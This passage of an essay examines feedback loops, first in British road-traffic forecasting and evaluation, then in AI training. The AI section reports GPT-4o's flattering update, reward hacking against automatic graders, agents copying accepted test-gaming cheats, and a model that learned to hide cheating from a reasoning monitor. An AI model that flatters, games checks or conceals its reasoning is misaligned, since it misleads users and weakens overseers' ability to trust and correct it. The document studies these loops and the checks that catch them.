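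The government published the report in December 1994 with a reply (Hansard, 1994). The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted that traffic might sometimes rise by more than the usual methods allowed for, and had the department check every national road scheme then being planned. He still held that new roads do not generate many entirely new trips, and called some of the committee's work inconclusive. In particular, he said there was not enough evidence for a simple rule linking the time drivers save to the extra distance they travel.

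In 2018, RAND Europe's *A review of induced travel demand* updated the evidence for the department and again found induced traffic, although most of it came from studies of large cities outside the UK. The department has only partly changed its practice, because its models still normally assume that new roads induce no additional van or lorry traffic, an assumption Goodwin calls untenable.

### Counting traffic after the road opens

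The committee had also asked for better monitoring. Before 1994, department officials had argued that if induced traffic existed, forecasts that ignored it would turn out too low. When the forecasts did turn out too low, the officials blamed an underestimate of national traffic growth and proposed to adjust for it, which would have removed the apparent evidence of induced traffic. The available data were too poor to settle the argument.

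Since 2002 England's national roads agency has checked every major scheme through a programme called Post-Opening Project Evaluation, or POPE. An American review, the National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research*, called it the only regular programme known in North America or Europe to check forecasts for untolled roads. The agency has had several names, including Highways England and now National Highways. Two of its summaries give the main results:

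| | 2015 summary | 2019 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes covered | 81 | 85 |
| Traffic forecasts within 15 per cent of the count after opening | 68% | 59% |
| Schemes reported to have induced traffic | 8 | 24% |

Planners had expected 41 per cent of the schemes in Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) to induce traffic. The schemes saved time worth about £23 billion over their lifetimes, roughly 30 per cent less than forecast, but still returned about £3 for every £1 spent. The agency thought the shortfall had probably occurred because traffic grew less than forecast.

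The low figures for induced traffic are doubtful. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) of Major Schemes* (2015) explains that analysts generally counted vehicles crossing a "screenline", an imaginary line across a scheme and the roads near it. This helps separate new traffic from drivers who only changed route. But analysts still had to decide how much traffic would have grown anyway, and according to the summary, the recession after 2008 might have masked induced traffic.

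Goodwin's criticism goes further. In his account, the evaluators compared traffic after opening with the original forecast, and since 1989 the national forecasts behind those figures had been too high. A constructed case shows how this hides induced traffic:

| | Vehicles a day |
|---|---|
| Before the widening | 50,000 |
| Forecast after the widening, with no induced traffic | 60,000 |
| Count after the widening | 58,000 |
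| Expected count if traffic had grown as it did on similar roads nearby | 52,000 |

Traffic is 2,000 vehicles below the forecast, and by that comparison the road seems to have induced none, but it is 6,000 vehicles above the level on similar roads. Some of those 6,000 may have come from parallel routes, and a screenline can help to estimate how many. Officials had wanted to correct the national forecasts when they were too low, but the agency did not correct them when they were too high and a correction would have revealed more induced traffic.

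Lynn Sloman and colleagues used the comparison with similar roads in a 2017 report for the Campaign to Protect Rural England, a countryside charity. They found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had reported, or more. The charity had campaigned against road-building, but the agency adopted much the same method in 2024.

The new method has had little time to produce results. In February 2026 the government published 16 evaluations, all of smart motorways, which use electronic signs to control traffic and often open the hard shoulder as a lane. The *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* by ORR, the regulator, reports that eight of the 11 schemes checked after five years were not on track to give the value for money planners had expected, and six were not achieving their forecast time savings. Nearly all of these evaluations still used the old method. Goodwin found at least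 one, for part of the M1, that compared traffic with regional trends, but its data ended in 2022 and the pandemic had disrupted traffic everywhere.

The timing of the evaluations is another weakness. National Highways' *POPE methodology note* (2024) schedules one main evaluation, three years after opening. If induced traffic takes longer than that to build up, as the estimates of 10 and 20 per cent imply, this evaluation will miss some of it. Goodwin recommends redoing all the old evaluations with the new method. That would cost far less than a new experiment, because the agency has already counted the traffic.

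The evidence for a feedback loop is therefore stronger for road forecasts than for the fire models. The forecasts helped to justify roads, and the roads attracted traffic. Evaluations then compared the forecasts with traffic counts, and Highways England said that it used these evaluations to improve later appraisals. It is less clear how often planners fitted new forecasts to traffic that earlier roads had induced. From 1989, Britain's national forecasts were consistently too high, but officials kept revising them downwards, so they did not keep rising.

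### Roads that nobody built and models that nobody tested

The National Academies' review found that most studies of untolled roads outside England showed 3 to 11 per cent more traffic than forecast. Leaving induced traffic out of the forecasts could explain the difference, but so could unexpected growth in car ownership. A British study of 44 projects from the 1960s and early 1970s found no sign that newer or more sophisticated methods had been more accurate.

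All these studies are subject to selective observation, because traffic can be counted only on roads that were built. Imagine two proposed toll roads that would each carry 20,000 vehicles a day. Forecasters predict 25,000 for one and 15,000 for the other, so on average they are right. The government builds only the road with the higher forecast, and evaluators conclude that forecasters exaggerate. The review mentions this as one possible reason why toll roads and railways tend to fall short of their forecasts. The usual explanation is that promoters are too optimistic, and traffic counts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

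Many urban models were never compared with what happened. In the 1960s American planning agencies paid for large computer models to forecast where people would live, work and travel across a whole region, often 20 years ahead. In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which argued that the models had achieved none of their goals. Lee listed seven "sins", including that the models were designed to reproduce too much of the city at once and to serve too many purposes. He also argued that they needed enormous amounts of data and money, but their results were still too coarse for most decisions. Their equations interacted in ways that even the modellers could not follow, so it was hard to know whether a result came from the theory or from an adjustment someone had made to keep the output plausible.

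Sponsors often lost interest in a model within a few years, long before the date of its forecast. Once officials had abandoned a model, it could hardly form a feedback loop, but nobody learned whether its forecasts would have been any good. Lee advised starting from a particular problem and building only very simple models. The RAND fire project fits that advice. Green and Kolesar call its siting model the simplest the team developed, and also the most influential and enduring.

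Lee pronounced large urban models dead too early. In 1994 Michael Wegener reviewed about a dozen that were in working order, and argued that better data and faster computers had removed some of the old obstacles. Faster computers do less to address Lee's complaint that nobody could follow the equations. The fire department's siting model was simple, yet within 30 years its users no longer understood the code. In 2014 Michael Batty, who had built urban models since the 1970s, asked whether the enthusiasm for "smart cities" would repeat the experience with those earlier models.

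Researchers can test an old model that no one runs anymore if they have its forecast, the date of the forecast and the assumptions behind it, which they can compare with a census or a traffic count. According to the National Academies' review, the lack of such records, especially archived forecasts, is probably the biggest limit on the field.

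## Applying the checks to AI systems that learn from their own effects

Highway planners waited years for a traffic count, but a company that runs a chatbot can collect users' reactions within hours and train the next version on them. It can also train on text that earlier models wrote, or use one program to grade another's output. In each case, the company's own models help produce the data.

Some of these loops feed into training, which changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Others operate only at run time, when the weights stay fixed but the model responds to text that other models have just written. The two kinds need different repairs, because deleting a shared file can stop a run-time loop but can't undo training.

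### Training on user approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure in ChatGPT. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not report how much each one contributed, so the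 ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

Before launch, the new version generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no launch test specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions.

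An A/B test can give strong evidence because it compares two versions over the same period. But OpenAI's test was an example of circular validation, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data the company had just added to the rewards. In an invented example, users are wrong about something important in 5 per cent of conversations. They approve of 30 per cent of the answers that correct them and 90 per cent of the answers that agree with them.

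| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken users whom the model corrects | 80% | 40% |
| Approval in those conversations | 42% | 66% |
| Approval in all other conversations | 80% | 80% |
| Overall approval | 78.1% | 79.3% |

The new version wins the test, and its whole advantage comes from mistakes that it no longer corrects.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

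OpenAI used user ratings to shape the update, then evaluated it with new ratings, which helped to justify its launch. The flattery could have grown from one version to the next only if OpenAI had also trained a later model on ratings of the flattering answers. OpenAI's account does not describe such training, and the update's quick withdrawal limited how many of those ratings the company could collect.

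OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. But some people enjoy flattery for a long time, so their satisfaction is not an independent measure of whether the advice was good.

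The table applies the historical checks to this loop. OpenAI published no prices, so the last column lists only the kinds of cost to expect.

| Check | What it would be here | Reported use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Conversations chosen by chance, whether or not the user clicked a button | OpenAI's account does not mention one | Readers' time and users' privacy |
| Independent measure | Expert ratings that play no part in the rewards | Expert testers before launch; sycophancy tests added after the rollback | Experts' time |
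| Deliberate variation | Otherwise identical versions trained with and without the button signal | Separate tests of each change, then an A/B test of the whole update | An extra training run for each version |
| Verification before action | Someone with the power to stop a launch over a behaviour problem | Promised after the rollback | Later launches |
| Appeal | A route by which a complaint from a user or tester leads to an investigation | Staff monitored user feedback, but OpenAI describes no formal route | Staff to investigate |

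### Training on model-written text

Text from chatbots ends up on the web, where developers collect training data. Developers also use models to write training text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested what happens when each model learns from the one before it. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this.

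When later generations received none of the original text, the models' perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. When every generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The two experiments also differed in length of training, so the retained text may not explain all of the difference.

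When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose each text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular fact, and each generation writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 37 per cent. If that happens, the next model can't learn the fact from that dataset, and later models can't recover it from their predecessors. Shumailov and colleagues called this process "model collapse". It resembles selective observation, because what one model writes determines which cases the next model is trained on.

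Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers usually add new data to old data instead of replacing it. They trained a series of small models on children's stories, with each model generating stories to train the next. Errors on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original dataset, whether or not people wrote it.

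A simplified model explains the difference. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same one unit of error, so the total after ten rounds is ten units. If data accumulate, the second round adds at most a quarter of a unit, the third a ninth, and so on. The total is then at most 1.55 units after ten rounds, and it stays below 1.65 however many rounds follow. However, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating data, errors still rose, though slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

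*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It argues that the damage generally persists in a mixture of real and generated data unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped growing. Someone deciding whether to use such a model needs to know how large the error is and which cases it affects. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Gerstgrasser's 2024 paper, consider catastrophic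 collapse avoidable but take the loss of rare cases seriously.

Keeping all the old data also keeps old mistakes. Hardt calculated how quickly fresh real data removes them. If every new training set is 10 per cent fresh real text and 90 per cent text from the latest model, 35 per cent of the original error remains after ten rounds. If the developer instead keeps everything and adds batches with the same mix, each as large as the initial dataset, 81 per cent remains after ten rounds. The calculation assumes unlimited samples, so it leaves out the random losses that cause collapse.

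Developers usually filter generated text before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied filtering with a verifier, a person or program that accepts or rejects each item. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on the 10 per cent of its images that a verifier rated most realistic. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. Without filtering, quality fell sharply. But the best verifier had learned from those 60,000 real images, so the improvement depended on real data. With weaker verifiers, the gains stopped early or reversed.

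Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering pulls the results towards the verifier's own estimate, even if it is wrong. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12 and the model starts at 7. In this example each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier:

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the verifier | Distance from the truth |
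|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

A developer who measured progress with the same verifier would see improvement every round, even though the model had been getting worse since the first one.

For tasks without a clear test of correctness, *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) recommends holding the reference fixed, so that the teacher or marking scheme doesn't change freely with the model it judges. Filtering isn't always necessary. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) points to models that improved after training on their own unfiltered output, and suggests that this strengthens abilities a model already has.

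Generated text can work well at larger scales. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 1,000 models. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on generated textbooks did worse than those trained on web text. *It's All Training* (2026) trained models entirely on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. On multiple-choice tests, they scored about five points below a leading model of similar size that had trained on far more text. Both studies cover a single round of training on generated text, so they are weak evidence about what happens when each generation of models writes training text for the next.

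This loop returns to training by definition. The same checks take a different form:

| Check | What it would be here | Reported use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Original documents chosen by chance and kept in every round | Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% in an experiment | Storage and rights to human-written text |
| Independent measure | Error on real text that no model wrote or filtered | Researchers routinely test on original data | Keeping the test text out of training |
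| Deliberate variation | Matched models trained on real, generated and mixed text | Kang and colleagues did this | Over 100,000 hours of processor time in their study |
| Verification before action | A check of each text against a source before training | Common, according to Yi and colleagues, though often by another model | The verifier, and correction of its bias |
| Appeal | A way to report a false passage and have it removed before the next round | These studies describe none | Staff to trace each passage to its source |

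### AI graders and accepted work

Developers can't read every answer that a model writes in training, so they often use a program to grade the answers. The program may run software tests or be another language model. Reward hacking means getting a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks with automatic graders and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16 per cent. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often 13 models actually cheated and found rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent. If the developer rewards the answers that passed, including those that passed by cheating, the cheating feeds back into the model's training.

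Making the same grader stricter may not be enough to prevent cheating. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions with an AI grader that followed a checklist. With weak graders, the models' scores rose sharply, but the gains did not carry over to stronger reference graders. Stronger graders reduced the cheating but did not prevent it where the checklist left out important kinds of failure. Reviewers of disability cases had the same difficulty when they used the same rulebook as the examiners.

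Changing the task can expose a shortcut. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a test in which the grader also checks an answer on a logically equivalent version of the problem. A general rule works on both versions, but a shortcut fails on the second. In controlled experiments, training with the ordinary grader produced shortcuts, and training that also checked the equivalent versions eliminated them.

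The best-documented loop of this kind involves ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this use rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff later found that "Nerdy", a playful style that users could choose, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they examined, the reward signal for this style tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

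OpenAI staff then compared outputs during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion in both, so the habit had spread beyond the style that OpenAI rewarded. Staff also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI explained that reusing model-written answers as training examples completes the feedback loop. There is evidence for each step, but OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without those examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the habit.

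OpenAI retired the style, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. A crude filter would also have deleted good examples, since most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, so they gave it an instruction in OpenAI's coding tool to suppress mentions of goblins.

Cheating can also spread without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents, which are programs that use a language model and software tools to carry out a task. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told it to report a faulty test and forbade workarounds. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

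In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the record and the messages to find out what would stop this. The results come from several experiments with one model, so small differences between rows mean little:

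| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but verification didn't fully stop the cheating from spreading, because the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

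The models' weights never changed, so this loop ran only through the text that agents could read. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted and stayed in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

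Vaid notes that nobody knows whether accepted cheats would have a lasting effect if developers put them in a shared memory or a training set. Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those experiments do not show how often one would appear in ordinary use.

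Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used reinforcement learning to produce cheating in some agents and found that it spread at run time to others, including stronger models. The cheating could also lead a system to send more tasks to the agents that cheat. This adds selective observation, because those agents then produce more of the work that others see. Cheating that spreads at run time feeds back into training only if a developer later trains on the accepted work.

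| Check | What it would be here | Reported use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Submissions chosen by chance, including those that no detector flagged | Vaid's readers checked 10% of unflagged work | Reading time; Vaid's readers were language models, which may miss the same things |
| Independent measure | Hidden tests or a grader that plays no part in training | The rubric study used separate reference graders | A second set of tests, kept secret |
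| Deliberate variation | Equivalent problems, or the same record with different labels | Vaid varied labels; OpenAI compared outputs with and without the Nerdy prompt | Extra runs |
| Verification before action | Hidden tests before work enters a shared record or training set | Vaid recommends it; OpenAI filtered training data after finding the goblins | Slower acceptance |
| Appeal | A way to report a faulty test and reverse an acceptance | Vaid tested a reversal notice in experiments | Someone to judge each report |

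### How many cases to check by hand

Suppose a developer wants to know whether at least 1 per cent of a chatbot's answers contain a serious failure. If the rate is exactly 1 per cent, a randomly chosen answer has a 99 per cent chance of being fine, and the chance that *n* such answers are all fine is 0.99 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5 per cent at 299 answers, so checking 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.

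| Aim | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing a failure, if the rate is 1% | 299 |
| 99% chance of seeing one | 459 |
| 95% chance, if readers recognise only half of the failures | 598 |
| 95% chance, if the failure rate is 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point | about 1,500 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% after an update | about 2,300 from each version |

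At five minutes an answer, the first check takes one reader about 25 hours, and the last takes about 380 hours, or nearly ten working weeks. These times are almost the same whether the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day or a billion. Even if the reader finds no failures in 299 answers, the failure rate could still be just under 1 per cent, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million answers.

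A simple random sample can also miss a problem that affects only a small group. In a random sample of 299 ChatGPT responses, only about seven would have used the Nerdy style. A developer who suspects a problem in such a group can sample it more heavily and then weight the results, as the IRS can with the broad part of its AI-guided tax sample.

### Where AI differs from tax returns and patrol cars

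One obvious problem with the comparison is that AI systems can change much faster. The IRS kept its audit formulas for years, so a review that took a year could still improve the next formula. OpenAI's flattering update reached users within two days. A check that takes a month has to happen before such a launch or during a slower one. The scale also differs, since a caseworker's mistake usually affects one family at a time, while a badly chosen reward signal can affect every conversation at once.

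The IRS could also draw its sample from a list of the year's tax returns, but nobody has a list of what people will ask a chatbot next month, and their questions may depend on its earlier answers. OpenAI noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. A random sample of conversations from that earlier year would have contained too few of these requests, so a developer has to keep drawing new samples.

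A check can also sample the wrong unit. Testing Vaid's agents one at a time would have found a cheating rate of 7 per cent and missed what happened in teams. For agents that share their work, a developer should sample whole teams and the records they read.

Models may also behave differently when tested, and training can make this worse. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning and detected cheating. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. This resembles a reporting effect, because only the record improved. Unlike the Washington police who undervalued stolen goods, a model need not understand that it is being judged, because training reinforces whatever gets past the monitor. Developers therefore need at least one measure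 that they never use as a reward.

AI developers have some advantages over the agencies of the 1970s. Kansas City had no reliable log of its patrol cars, while a developer can store every prompt, answer, reward and model version, subject to users' privacy. But these logs seldom record what happened after the conversation. If a chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine, the logs would usually not show whether the person stopped or became ill.

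Experiments on AI systems are also far easier to run. The Kansas City patrol experiment took a year, while Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. A developer can give two versions of a model the same prompt, whereas police cannot patrol the same night twice. This comparison works best for single answers. In a long conversation, a different first answer would have changed what the user wrote next, so replaying the old messages to a new version only approximates the conversation they would have had.

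Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day, whereas New York could not undo years without a fire company. But restoring the weights does not remove the ratings that users gave the faulty version, the text it wrote, or the work that other agents copied from it. A developer who withdraws a version should therefore label everything collected while it was running, so that nobody later trains on that material by mistake.
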